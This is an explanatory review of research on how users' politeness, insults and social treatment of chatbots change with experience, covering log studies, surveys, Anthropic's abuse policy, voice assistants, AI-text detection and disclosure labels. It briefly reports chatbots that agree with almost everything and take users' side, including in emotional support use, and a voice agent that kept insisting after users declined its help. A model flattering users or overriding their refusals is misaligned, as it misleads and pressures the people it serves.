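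Schneider and colleagues also suggest imitation as a possible cause. Users may pick up the style of the chatbot's fluent, courteous replies, as people often do with each other, without necessarily thinking of the chatbot any differently. Copying words can't explain the result, because the models used "please" and "thanks" less than the users did. The models often apologised, mostly when refusing a request, but users rarely copied that. Users could still have picked up a more conversational tone.

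Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, examined whether users adapt to a chatbot's style over a conversation. They scored 15,881 of the longer conversations in WildChat on how closely each message matched the one before it in vocabulary, grammatical words, emotional tone, and the use of courteous or hedging words. If users gradually adopted the chatbot's style, their scores should rise. The scores fell in 52% of conversations and rose in 48%, so there was hardly any trend. For courteous and hedging words alone, they fell in 49% and rose in 45%. This is some evidence against gradual imitation, but it doesn't rule out a brief burst of imitation after the first reply. Matching was highest at the start and dropped steeply over the first tenth or fifth of the conversation, as we would expect if users briefly adopted the chatbot's style and then returned to their own.

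None of these explanations requires users to start seeing the chatbot as a person, and the later fall in "please" fits poorly with the idea that they do. People may also drop formalities with each other as a conversation goes on, so the decline needs to be compared with conversations between people. *Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025) made this comparison in an experiment with 1,684 participants. According to Mehta and colleagues' summary, politeness declined faster over a session with an AI than with another person, and a human-like avatar slowed the decline. Although the experiment used a single model in mid-2024, the comparison with human partners makes it better evidence than the word counts from 2023, and it favours the common account, at least within one session.

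The late thanks are easier to explain, since nobody can thank a chatbot for an answer before getting one. In the cooking conversations, "thanks" also signaled that the last instruction was clear and the user was ready for another, as when one participant typed "Thanks, next step please".

### The reasons people give

Most people who are polite to chatbots probably do not think the chatbot would mind if they weren't. In the Ipsos survey, 64% of Britons disagreed that AI can feel emotion, and a similar share of users said they were polite to it.

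Many polite users describe a habit. A developer quoted in Scientific American's *Please Be Polite to ChatGPT* said "it's how I would talk to a real person who was helping me". This comes close to what Nass and Moon meant by mindlessness, except that the developer had noticed the habit and saw no reason to break it. Among the polite Americans in TechRadar's survey, 82% said that courtesy is "nice", whether to an AI or a human, and the other 18% said they were polite in case of an AI uprising. The two shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently could not give any other reason.

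Other polls found more reasons for being polite. One office worker told Talker Research, "I don't want to train myself to be rude even to a robot", because the habit might carry over. Others expected better answers. One of them, quoted in Scripps News' *Most office workers say please and thank you to AI*, reasoned that "AI learns from me". Ipsos found that 36% thought politeness made a helpful answer more likely, 32% thought it made answers more detailed and 30% more accurate. Caution about the future is also more common than the 18% TechRadar reported, at least in a mild form. In Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*, 39% of 2,000 respondents thought that people's past behaviour toward AI would one day be taken into account somehow. About half of the sample described themselves as polite, and a quarter as merely functional.

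People often have more than one reason for being polite, and what they tell a pollster may be an explanation they thought of afterwards. But if the reasons they give are roughly accurate, experience should affect each reason differently. A person who says "please" to avoid becoming rude has as much reason to do so in the thousandth conversation as in the first. Someone who is polite in case a future AI remembers can't find out from today's chatbots whether it will. But a user who hopes for better answers can leave out "please" for a week, and if the answers don't get worse, they no longer have that reason to type it.

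### Do polite requests get better answers?

Polite prompts sometimes get better answers from chatbots, but the benefit is modest and depends on the language and the model. Mehta and colleagues wrote 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, ranging from warm and friendly to insulting. They gave each prompt to five language models with no earlier conversation, after a polite one and after a rude one, then scored the 22,500 answers on eight qualities. Polite prompts improved the average score by up to 11%. In English, courteous and plainly direct prompts both worked well. Deferential, indirect prompts did best in Hindi and assertive ones in Spanish. Llama 3 was the most sensitive to tone, with scores varying by 11.5%, while GPT-4o Mini was less affected by rudeness.

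An English speaker who drops "please" but stays direct therefore probably loses little. The eight qualities included clarity, depth and readability but not factual accuracy, so the study doesn't show whether the 30% who expect more accurate answers are right. The models were also well behind those in use at the end of 2026, and newer ones may respond to tone differently.

Elsweiler and colleagues looked at how much information polite users get. They turned the styles from their cooking conversations into instructions for a language model that played the cook, and added an insulting style. They then ran 18,000 conversations in total, with one of three small models playing the assistant, and counted the separate pieces of useful information in the replies. Compared with hyper-efficient cooks, polite ones got replies that were 18% to 26% longer and contained 9% to 18% more information for each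 step of the recipe, depending on the model.

Politeness may not explain all of the extra information. The simulated cooks could ask up to two questions per step, and those whose style was built around "next" probably asked fewer, so part of the difference may be answers to extra questions. The cooks who asked the most questions were only moderately polite, yet they got the most information. The comparison with the insulting cooks is more useful, though it covers only these small models. Replies to insults were 16% to 32% longer than replies to polite messages but contained roughly the same amount of information.

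Thanking a chatbot in a separate message can't improve the answer it has already given, and it uses energy because the chatbot generates another reply. InternetUA's *Не дякуйте ШІ* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the British government drafted guidance advising civil servants not to send chatbots needless thanks after an answer.

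## Anger, insults and abuse

Shao and colleagues classed only 0.9% of conversations with Claude as rude, so insults are much rarer than thanks. They still help test the common account, because learning what a chatbot is could make insults either more or less common. A user who concludes that nobody is responsible for a wrong answer has less reason to call the chatbot an idiot, but may also conclude that insults hurt nobody and stop holding back.

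### Blaming a person or hitting a printer

An insult typed to a chatbot could be venting, like thumping a jammed printer without expecting it to learn anything. It could also be blame of the kind people direct at each other, which is meant to be understood. Or it could be a tactic. A user who types "are you stupid? I said MONDAY" is also correcting the chatbot, and may hope that the anger will make it take the correction seriously.

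The wording of a complaint offers some clues about whether it is a social response. "This is useless" is a comment on the answer, while "you never listen" is an accusation. But second-person blame is weak evidence, because people say "you" to objects too. Kopylova, in *Почему мы унижаем чат-ботов*, imagines someone calling a washing machine a dumb piece of iron and telling it to hurry up, though nobody greets or thanks a washing machine. Demanding an explanation isn't much better evidence, because asking a chatbot why it changed a date may produce a useful reply.

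A demand for an apology is stronger evidence that a user is treating the chatbot socially, since an apology doesn't fix the answer. Remorse is too, because a user who types "sorry I shouted at you" once the problem is solved gains nothing practical, and few people apologise to other machines, such as printers. Researchers could also check whether users calm down when the chatbot apologises but its next answer is just as wrong, which would mean the apology had worked as it would between people.

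A survey by Tidio, a company that sells chatbots, comes closest to looking for such signs. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports that most respondents had sworn at a chatbot at least once, and that users were often rude and polite in the same conversation. That mixture looks more like a quarrel with a person than like anger at a machine, though thanking a chatbot after swearing at it doesn't show that the user regrets swearing.

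### A third of American users

In November 2026, the analytics company Searchable reported that 33% of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude "in the past year" (NEWStalk 870, *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?*). According to 24 Kanal's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026), Searchable analysed 8 million messages that users had voluntarily shared, covering September 2025 to September 2026, although NEWStalk 870 called the study a survey. Analysing messages avoids relying on people's memory of how they behaved, but those who agree to share their messages may not be typical. The study was probably also meant as publicity, since the two people who commented on the results were Searchable's heads of content and digital PR.

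A third of users can have been rude at least once even if only 0.9% of conversations are rude. If every conversation had a 0.9% chance of being rude, a person with 45 conversations a year would have about a one-in-three chance of being rude at least once that year. Some people are much ruder than others, so it would take more than 45 conversations each for a third of users to have been rude.

The same arithmetic shows why the 33% can't be used to tell whether people get angrier with experience. With the same 0.9% chance of rudeness in each conversation, 9% of people who had ten conversations a year would have been rude at least once, compared with 84% of people who had two hundred. Heavy users would look far more hostile even though they were no ruder in any given conversation. The press reports break the results down by sex, age, education and state, but not by how long people had used chatbots.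 Men used 33% more derogatory language than women. Users aged 35 to 44 swore more than those aged 18 to 24, but age is a poor measure of experience with chatbots.

Searchable also counted 19.1 derogatory words in every 10,000 that users typed or said. Nevada had the highest rate, at 22.7. This measure is less useful here because it may include swear words and slurs that weren't aimed at the chatbot. For example, a user who wants help with a letter to "my idiot landlord" could add to the total.

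葉 (2026) reports in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* that 52% of the hostile messages followed a failure: the chatbot had ignored an instruction, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. Such failures would annoy users whether they see the chatbot as a colleague or as a tool. Another 8% came after the chatbot had refused a request on safety grounds or lectured the user. A lecture mainly offends when it seems to come from a person, so these messages look more like social responses. But the 8% also includes refusals, which could anger users even if they see the chatbot as a tool.

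### Whether insults work

Searchable's authors, quoted by 24 Kanal, found that chatbots had fixed 31% of the problems by the end of the conversation when users swore in their complaints, compared with 41% when users calmly corrected them. The problem definitely remained in 35% of the cases with swearing and 24% of the calm ones. (葉 gives 24% and 35% as the success rates with and without insults, apparently having mixed up the figures for failure.)

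These results don't show that swearing made the answers worse. People are more likely to swear at the fourth failed attempt than at the first, and a problem that remains after three attempts is harder to fix. Angry messages may also be less clear. When David Ross, who runs AI workshops for teachers, asked Claude about this, it replied that abusive prompts often describe the task badly and contain more typos. *Should Students Be Polite to AI?* (Ross, 2026) also mentions a small study of GPT-4o in which rude prompts got better results than polite ones on multiple-choice questions. The experimenters chose the tone, so difficult questions could not have caused the rudeness. But answering a single multiple-choice question is very different from continuing a long conversation that has gone wrong.

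Users who insult chatbots to get better answers will probably do it less once they notice that a plain correction works at least as well. People who are only venting don't have this reason to stop.

### Knowing that nobody is there

Antonella De Angeli and Sheryl Brahnam made the classic argument that people become more abusive when they know they are talking to a machine. In *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners* (2008), they analysed the vocabulary of spontaneous conversations with Jabberwacky, a chatbot that built its replies from what earlier users had typed. About 10% of the word stems were abusive, and about 11% of the sample dealt with hard-core sex. Users kept returning to the question of who was the human and who was the machine, and they tested what the chatbot could do.

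De Angeli and Brahnam saw the abuse of chatbots as disinhibition, a loss of the restraint people normally show each other. An insulted person may be hurt, hit back or tell others, and a chatbot seems to do none of these things. They also thought the abuse was a problem for *The Media Equation*, whose supporters had paid little attention to unpleasant behaviour. In their view, people treated a talking computer as something between an object and a person.

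In 2015, Jennifer Hill, Randolph Ford and Ingrid Farreras compared 100 instant-messaging conversations between people with 100 conversations with Cleverbot, Jabberwacky's successor, and found more profanity in the chatbot conversations. This fits the disinhibition argument, but Jabberwacky and Cleverbot were both made for entertainment. People came to see what they would say, and insults are an obvious thing to try. Jabberwacky could also repeat earlier users' insults, so some of the abuse may have been retaliation. People who swear at a chatbot because it has ruined a spreadsheet are in a different situation.

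More recent evidence on beliefs is indirect. Kopylova describes an early study in which people were more aggressive toward a chatbot the less they thought it had a mind, but being angry with a chatbot could also make people less willing to believe it has one. In a Talker Research survey of Americans, 27% agreed that it is fine to be rude to AI or shout at it because it has no feelings. Men agreed more often than women (34% against 20%) and also swore more in Searchable's data, though they may swear more in general.

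The disinhibition argument is a reason to expect insults to increase early in a user's experience, but there is no clear reason for the increase to continue for months. Nearly all users know what the machine is before they start, as Weizenbaum's secretary did in the 1960s, so experience has little to teach them about that. New users may not know that nothing happens after an insult, but they probably learn this within a few conversations if the chatbot answers abuse with a patient apology.

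Disinhibition also doesn't explain why people are angry. In Searchable's data, at least half of the hostile messages followed a failure, and experience can change how often failures happen. Practised users may run into fewer mistakes because they write clearer requests, or more because they hand over harder jobs. The number of insults could therefore fall over a year even if users had become less restrained, or rise even if they had become more patient.

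A better measure would be how often the same person insults the chatbot after comparable failures, early on and months later. Programming logs would suit this because they often show when code failed its tests. If a programmer swears after one failed test in fifty during the first week and after one in ten during the sixth month, their restraint has weakened.

### Ending conversations and banning cruelty

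In August 2025 Anthropic enabled two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, to end a conversation in response to abuse, though the user can start a new one straight away. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won't Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) quotes the company as calling the feature "part of our exploratory work on potential model welfare". Claude was to use it only as a last resort, after repeated refusals and attempts to redirect the user had failed, and not if someone seemed at risk of harming themselves or others. Anthropic expected the vast majority of users never to encounter it, but has not published figures on how often it is used.

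On 8 October 2026, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a clause in the company's *Usage Policy* that took effect on 12 November. The clause forbids "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". If users violate any part of the policy, the company may warn them, limit their access or close their accounts. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026), Claude may also end extreme conversations on the Claude.ai website and in Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

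In the announcement, as Goa quotes it, Anthropic said that the rule was "meant to apply only in extreme cases" of repeated cruelty "with no discernible purpose". It does not ban swearing, although NEWStalk 870 reported that Anthropic was warning users not to swear at their chatbot. It also exempts ordinary frustration, pushback, dark fiction and research on the models. Most of the outbursts that Searchable linked to failures would presumably be allowed. The rule seems aimed at the kind of abuse people directed at Jabberwacky, which they insulted for the sake of it and not because anything had gone wrong.

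Anthropic's main reason is caution about the possible moral status of its models. Roth reports in *Claude AI will end ‘persistently harmful or abusive user interactions’* that in 2025 the company pointed to Claude's "apparent distress" in such conversations. It is also examining whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration. In *Anthropic Bans Cruelty Toward Claude*, a post on the technology forum Slashdot, CubicleZombie (2026) says the company admits there is no evidence that Claude can suffer but holds that the uncertainty justifies precaution. Goa notes that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, and Pope Leo XIV have publicly rejected the idea that AI could be conscious.

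Searchable's chief executive, Chris Donnelly, supports the rule for a different reason. 葉 reports his view that it may stop demeaning behaviour from spreading to how people treat each other. This argument doesn't depend on whether Claude can feel anything. The habit could plausibly carry over if users who insult a chatbot are practising how they speak to people, but there is less reason to expect this if insulting it is more like hitting a printer.

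Critics object that the rule encourages anthropomorphism. The A.V. Club made the point in its headline, *Anthropic updates policies to outlaw "abusing" its imaginary friends*, and a Slashdot commenter said being cruel to a program was like being cruel to a bucket of water. Ross argues that schools punish students for mistreating people because people have inherent worth, so he is convinced that punishing students for mistreating AI will lead them to equate AI with people. Anthropic's policy gives the objection some support, since it lists the rule alongside bans on bullying people and glorifying animal cruelty.

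But a rule can protect something without implying that it has feelings. Ross expects schools to handle an hour spent abusing a chatbot under existing rules against disruption and wasting resources. He still models polite prompts for his students, though he thinks teachers must explain why. Users also may not accept a company's stated reasons. One Slashdot commenter suspected that Anthropic just wanted to save computing power, and a user who believes that has no reason to attribute more of an inner life to Claude.

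A chatbot that ends the conversation may affect users more than a clause few of them read, because they see it happen and it looks as if the chatbot has taken offence. Researchers could have the same chatbot end abusive conversations with two groups, telling one that this saves computing power and the other that the model may have interests of its own. If only the second group came to attribute more feelings to the chatbot, the explanation would be the cause. If both groups did, the critics would have reason to worry about the feature itself.

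## How users come to notice the machine

Users who know from the start that a chatbot is a program can still learn how it converses differently from a person. The common account depends on users noticing these differences and becoming less social toward the chatbot as a result. The differences were hard to miss in the voice assistants of the 2010s. It is less certain that noticing them makes users less social, because some of the differences encourage people to confide in a chatbot.

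### What gives a chatbot away

| Pattern | What people expect of each other | What a user might change |
|---|---|---|
| The same phrases and the same shape of reply keep returning | People word a reply for the occasion | Skim the replies and answer in a word or two |
| The chatbot agrees with almost everything | Approval counts because people sometimes withhold it | Discount the praise, or come back for more of it |
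| It loses what the user told it earlier | Acquaintances remember what matters to you | Repeat the background each time, or stop sharing it |
| A page of text appears within seconds | Help costs the helper time and effort | Ask for a tenth revision without apologising |
| It makes errors no person would make, such as explaining a rule well and then breaking it | Someone who can explain a thing understands it | Check the answers and keep to simple tasks |
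| Rudeness has no consequences | People take offence and remember it | Drop courtesies, or speak more freely |

The last column is mostly conjecture, and the effects in it don't all go in the same direction. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a six-month study of 18 people in the United States who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Participants noticed that the chatbot tended to take their side, and many worried about it, but they often kept using it because other support was expensive or hard to get. One said, "I feel no shame or judgment when I am using this chatbot". Another brought it complaints that would have worn out friends and family. They confided in the chatbot partly because they had noticed that it never tires of anyone or thinks less of them. But the study recruited people who used chatbots for support every week, so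 it would have missed anyone whom the constant agreement had put off.

Speed can also make dealing with a machine easier. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 48 people a text editor in which an AI suggested changes. In one version, the AI's cursor moved through the text and typed each suggestion letter by letter, as a human editor would. Participants felt they understood the AI's intentions better, but they also had to wait for it and felt watched. Writers have less reason to feel watched when suggestions simply appear.

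### A model of decline from robotics

In *The Dynamics of Anthropomorphism in Robotics*, Lemaignan, Fink and Dillenbourg (2014) proposed that people react most strongly to a robot soon after meeting it, then less as they get used to it, until their reactions level off. In their model, a user comes to the first meeting with an "initial capital" of anthropomorphism, which depends on the user's personality, the robot's design and the purpose of the encounter.

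During *initialization*, which lasts from a few seconds to a few hours, the novelty effect raises reactions to a peak. During *familiarization*, which takes up to several days, the user watches the robot, learns to predict what it will do and increasingly regards it as a tool. In the final stage, *stabilization*, reactions settle at a level that may be zero or well above it, depending on the person, the robot and the situation.

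Surprises interrupt the decline in users' social reactions. Suppose a robot always takes the same route between two rooms and one day takes another. If the user thinks it had a reason, they may credit it with richer thoughts than before and react to it more socially for a while. If the change looks like a fault, they may react less socially. Whether the robot's program actually planned the detour makes no difference. Weizenbaum described something similar in ELIZA's users, who invented clever reasons for its odd replies.

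The evidence behind the model is modest. Lemaignan and colleagues drew on a literature review, a long-term field study of a vacuum-cleaning robot in people's homes, and two unfinished experiments with children and robots. Their curve is a sketch with no measurements on it, and they called the report preliminary. Because the final level can be anything from zero upwards, the model fits a wide range of outcomes, but it would not easily fit reactions that grew steadily for months or began to fall only after half a year.

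The curve tracks how much users visibly treat chatbots as human, but the explanation for its fall is about what users think. The model therefore relies on the assumption that behaviour follows belief, which is the weakest part of the common account.

It may also transfer poorly to chatbots. A vacuum cleaner does only a few things, so its owner can learn them all within days. Chatbot users keep asking new questions and can't predict the answers, but they can learn to predict the style, such as the opening compliment and the closing offer of further help. A user might therefore tire of a chatbot's style in the first week and still find its answers surprising a year later.

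### Siri, Google Now and Alexa

The clearest reports of decline from before language models concern voice assistants. For *Like Having a Really Bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed nine men and five women between November 2014 and February 2015. All had used an assistant regularly for at least a month, usually Apple's Siri.

All but one of the study's users started by playing with the assistant. They asked for jokes and songs, and one family asked Siri what the fox says. Then they tried to get things done. In most cases, users stopped expecting better after the assistant had failed at an important task two to six times. A magazine editor whom the study calls Sarah said she "gave it the benefit of the doubt" until she concluded "you're always going to be rubbish". Users like her kept the assistant for reminders and other simple jobs, or mostly stopped using it.

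All fourteen users had also changed how they spoke. They would start with a question like "should I take an umbrella" and shorten it until it worked, keeping only the keywords and pronouncing them carefully. One user had worked out that "weather" was enough and that the assistant "doesn't care what you say around it". The users dropped conversational manners with experience for a practical reason, since extra words didn't help and could give the assistant more to mishear.

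Experience made people curt, but so could their surroundings. Allan, a doctoral student, told the researchers that at home he would say "Siri, can you tell me what the weather's like today", but in the street, where other people could hear him, he just said where he wanted directions from and to. He was using the same assistant, and knew it equally well, in both places.

Disappointed users still saw human traits in the assistants. Those who knew more about the technology expected less, forgave more and tended to call Siri "it". Less technical users started with higher hopes and were more likely to describe it as a person. Sarah, who had written Siri off, compared it to a bad boyfriend and a bad PA, and swore that it had once answered her sarcasm with sarcasm. She may have been joking, but users could evidently think an assistant incompetent and still talk about it as a person. Luger and Sellen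 spoke to each person only once, so the history of play and disappointment relies on users' memories.

For *Once a kind friend is now a thing* (2019), Cho, Lee and Lee gave eight households an Amazon Echo, the speaker that runs the assistant Alexa, and tracked eight first-time users for twelve weeks through diaries, surveys and interviews. The users lost interest, and by the end they hardly used the speaker. Cho, Lee and Lee traced the users' expectations partly to the device's voice, physical form and fixed place in the home.

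This is a real change within users, which the title describes as a fall from friend to thing. But eight households is a very small sample, and using a device less is different from treating it less socially. A person who speaks to Alexa once a week may still say "please" each time. People also stop using things they never thought of as friends, such as exercise bikes.

### Which failures remain

Siri could barely follow a conversation. When a user named Allan asked about today's weather and then about tomorrow's, it offered to search the web for "what about tomorrow". Any current chatbot can handle that, but memory between conversations is less consistent. Some products keep selected details and others start afresh, and users can't easily tell what will be kept. A chatbot may quote an hour-old message word for word and have no record of it the next day, which is unlike how people forget.

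Chatbots still repeat phrases too, though the repetition is now easier to miss. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) compared AI-written text with similar human text and found the words "testament to" 222 times per million words in the AI's English, against 7 in the human sample. In models from different companies, the phrase turned up mainly after instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a language model follow requests.

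Whole replies follow patterns as well. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,265 AI replies and 1,290 human replies to people seeking support. The typical AI reply restates the problem and validates the person's feelings, then moves on to advice and information. One such template matched 83% to 90% of the AI replies, and 60% to 83% in a separate sample, while people's replies varied more. In the part of the study that collected ratings, readers judged the AI replies more empathic on average, at about 4.2 against 3.7 for the human ones, but they were rating individual replies. Someone who brings the chatbot a new problem every evening gets the same sequence each time, and may come to hear it as a routine.

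*Bloom* (2025), a field study of a chatbot that coached people in changing their habits, comes closest to showing what users do once they notice the machine. Many participants gradually shifted to one-word replies as the chatbot's questions became repetitive. These replies may have been a social response, even though they look like people giving up on conversation with a machine. Most of us would also answer in single words if a colleague asked the same questions every day.

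Chatbots can still get stuck too. The participants in *Graphing the Everyday* (2026) planned their routines with a voice agent built on a language model. They most often mentioned how natural it sounded, but it tended to repeat itself when they objected to its suggestions. One participant had told it "many times" that they didn't need its help, and it kept insisting on a time. The study attributes this to the narrow task that the agent's designers had built around the model. This failure is probably more jarring than Siri's were, because people expect a fluent speaker to understand when they say no.

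People may notice some of these patterns too late to change how they write. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of chat logs, users settle on two to four ways of phrasing requests within about five sessions, even though they keep bringing new tasks, and these phrasings differ from user to user. A user who first notices the template in the third month would have to break a habit nearly as old as their use of the chatbot.

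### Learning to recognise AI text

Some people become very good at recognising a language model's prose. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to judge whether articles were written by humans or AI. The four who never used language models for writing caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also flagged about half of the human ones, so they were close to guessing, though they were highly confident. The five who often used the models for writing and editing caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged about 4%. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles, without any training or feedback.

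About half of the experienced readers' explanations mentioned vocabulary, and over a third mentioned sentence structure, such as lists of exactly three items. The experienced readers knew which words the models overused, while inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word. Inexperienced readers also took correct grammar as a sign of a human writer, although people make more grammatical mistakes than the models do.

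Five people are too few to show much about experience, and they weren't a random sample. The researchers found one excellent judge and then recruited four others with similar backgrounds, so professional skill with prose may explain the result as much as time spent with chatbots. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) found no link between accuracy and how often its 254 Czech participants used AI, but it did find that feedback helped. Participants who learned the right answer after each pair of texts identified 65.1% correctly and improved as they went, compared with 55.4% for those who learned nothing until the end. Without feedback, participants were least accurate when they felt most certain. People who use chatbots ordinarily see plenty of text they know is AI-generated, but they seldom see a human version beside it or get corrected after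 a wrong guess.

Cues that people learn from one model can also fail with the next. One of Russell's five experts caught more than 86% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 16.7% of those by OpenAI's newer o1-pro. o1-pro often used contractions and slang, which this expert took as signs of a human writer.

Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They showed 3,824 people two answers to a question about a short story, one by a person and one by AI. Each person made one judgement, with some asked to pick out the AI's answer and others the human's. Half the sample saw answers by GPT-4 and half by the newer GPT-5. On a measure where guessing scores 0, people looking for the AI's answer scored 1.36 with GPT-4 and 0.77 with GPT-5, while those looking for the human's scored 1.10 and 0.27. Judges treated length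 as a sign of AI with both models, although only GPT-4 wrote longer answers than people did.

When frequent chatbot users had to find GPT-5's answer, they paid attention to punctuation and typing errors instead of length, and they did better than other people. They had no advantage when they had to find the human answer. Zhao and colleagues think exposure had recalibrated these users' judgement, but they compared different people at one point in time and did not follow anyone as they learned.

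AI seems to be harder to recognise in live conversation. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had 284 people take part in five-minute chats in which a judge wrote to a person and an AI at the same time. Neither frequent chatbot use nor knowledge of language models consistently helped judges tell them apart. The researchers delayed the AI's messages to disguise its speed, and in one condition they told it to act as an introverted young person who used slang. With that instruction, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, compared with 36% without it. Experienced users may mainly recognise a chatbot's default manner, which is what they meet in everyday use.

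Other 2026 work suggests that readers in general are poor at recognising AI text. Participants in *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) couldn't distinguish news written by any of six models from news written by people, although those with relevant expertise did better. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, lists professionals from running coaches to spine surgeons who failed at similar tasks in their own fields. AI text does still contain detectable signs, however. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested language models on 36,427 documents and found that the best were about as good as purpose-built detectors at recognising AI prose.

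### Does recognising AI text change how people treat the AI?

In detection experiments, people judge whether a human or a machine wrote a text. Chatbot users don't need this skill to know they are talking to a machine, but it may still change how they respond. A user who recognises "that sounds really difficult" as the opening of a template may find it less comforting and feel less inclined to say thank you. Whether labelling the text as machine-written has the same effect is a separate question, because reading a label doesn't require the skill.

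The evidence leans toward two separate abilities, though none of these studies measured both. Before their test, Milička's participants rated how far they agreed that AI cannot truly understand things as humans do. Their answers did not predict how well they recognised AI writing, with or without feedback. A single questionnaire item about belief is a crude measure and does not capture behaviour. But if learning to spot the machine's style usually went together with a more mechanical view of it, some connection should have appeared.

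People treat a text differently when they suspect that AI wrote it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examined Amazon reviews that accused books of being AI-written, perhaps wrongly in some cases. Those readers had paid for a book they assumed a person had written, so their complaint is against whoever sold it to them, and chatbot users have no such complaint.

People who are good at spotting AI prose can still feel sympathy for its source. The joint verdict of Russell's five experts was wrong about only one of 300 articles. One of these experts, on reaching a formulaic ending full of hope and inspiration, wrote "Hello, AI", then added, "Sometimes I feel sorry for AI", explaining that it must have a dreary time trying to please people. The remark was probably at least half a joke.

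## What being told changes

Users who learn to recognise a chatbot's habits do so without help. Disclosure requires no such skill, because it means telling users, once or repeatedly, that they are talking to an AI. California and New York both rely on it to protect people who grow attached to chatbots. But nearly all users already know that a chatbot is software when they start using it, so it isn't obvious what new information disclosure gives them.

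A user can know that no person is typing without understanding how the program produces its replies. Weizenbaum thought that understanding how the program works would make the magic crumble. Users who know that no person is typing may also not be thinking about it halfway through a conversation about a divorce. A reminder might bring it back to mind, even though it tells them nothing new.

### The same words under two labels

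To isolate the effect of being told that a partner is an AI, researchers show people identical text and vary only the author they name. In the labelling experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, 334 students at German universities spent about fifteen minutes trading answers to personal questions, such as one about their most treasured memory. About half believed their partner was another student, and the rest believed it was an AI. The partner's answers were written in advance, some by students and some by a Google language model, and both kinds appeared under both labels.

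Advice is a simpler case because nobody has to reply to it. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) had people rate advice to a friend facing a break-up, half of it written by people and half by GPT-4. In their second experiment, with 500 participants, every page showed the supposed author beside an icon of a person or a robot.

| Experiment | Measure | Human label | AI label |
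|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinert and colleagues | Closeness to the partner (1 to 9) | 4.17 | 3.72 |
| | Words written to the partner | 198 | 182 |
| | Share of words about oneself, feelings and other people | 34% | 34% |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Quality of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.91 | 3.60 |
| | Emotional empathy (1 to 5) | 3.41 | 3.08 |

The AI label made people feel less close to their partner, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but they still grew closer over the conversation. Closeness rose by 1.0 points among those who expected an AI and by 1.2 among those who expected a student. The label's effect did not differ significantly between replies by people and replies by the AI, so the claim in the study's title that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human" is stronger than this test supports.

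The label also changed behaviour a little, since participants wrote about 8% less to a supposed AI. They weren't more guarded in what they wrote, at least on the study's measure of confiding, which is the share of personal words in a message. That measure is crude, because "I had toast with my sister" would score highly, and a shorter message with the same share still contains slightly less about the writer. The researchers had also planned to measure trust with a game in which participants could send their partner real money, but nearly half sent the maximum, which left too little variation to analyse.

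Participants may have been cooler toward the AI partly because it seemed to be pretending. The partner always had a name, a home town and a course of study, and participants who thought it was an AI still read about its treasured memories. The AI label might reduce people's warmth less for an ordinary chatbot that makes no such claims.

In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, with 641 participants, the label made no significant difference to the advice's perceived quality or to any of three kinds of empathy. Every average was still lower under the AI label than under the human label, by between 0.04 and 0.22 points. A small effect that shows up reliably only when the label is hard to miss would produce the results of both experiments. In both, who actually wrote the advice mattered more than the label. In the second, participants rated GPT-4's advice about 4 for quality on average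 and human advice about 3.5, even though they rated advice lower when it was labelled as AI.

Reis, Reis and Kunde had found a similar penalty for medical advice in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024). Their 1,050 participants rated advice with an AI label as less empathic and less reliable, by a little over a quarter of a standard deviation on each measure, but just as easy to understand. According to Festor and colleagues, people in that research were also less willing to follow advice they thought an AI had helped to write.

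People's choices show a preference for human replies that may not appear in their ratings of the text. Festor and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rubin and colleagues in which participants shared an emotional experience, then chose between getting an AI's reply immediately and waiting for a person's. They were willing to wait significantly longer for the person's reply. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026) reports the pattern in its title. So some people value a sympathetic reply more when somebody took the trouble to write it, regardless of how well it reads.

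These experiments are seriously limited as evidence about chatbots because they compare people who think they are dealing with an AI with people who think they are dealing with a person, and ChatGPT's users were never in the second group. The results matter a great deal for covert bots. For a chatbot that everyone recognises as one, they suggest that knowing it is an AI makes users slightly cooler and briefer from their first message. That knowledge can't explain why the same users would become cooler still after six months, because they had it from the start.

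### Humanlike cues under a clear AI label

If knowing that a chatbot is an AI were enough to prevent social responses, making it more humanlike would have no effect on people who know. Huo, Li and Lin (2026), in *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, tested this with 536 people in China. All watched an interactive video about sleep that was labelled "AI-generated" throughout. In one version, a stylised avatar stood with its arms at its sides and began with a disclaimer. In the other, a lifelike presenter gestured, greeted the viewers and introduced itself as an AI.

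Viewers of the lifelike version felt more strongly that a warm, responsive presence was with them, despite the label. The lifelike version did not directly increase their trust in the health information. Viewers who felt more presence tended to find the presenter more credible, and those who found it credible tended to trust the information, but the researchers measured all of this at the same time, so it's unclear what caused what. The lifelike video was also 28 seconds longer.

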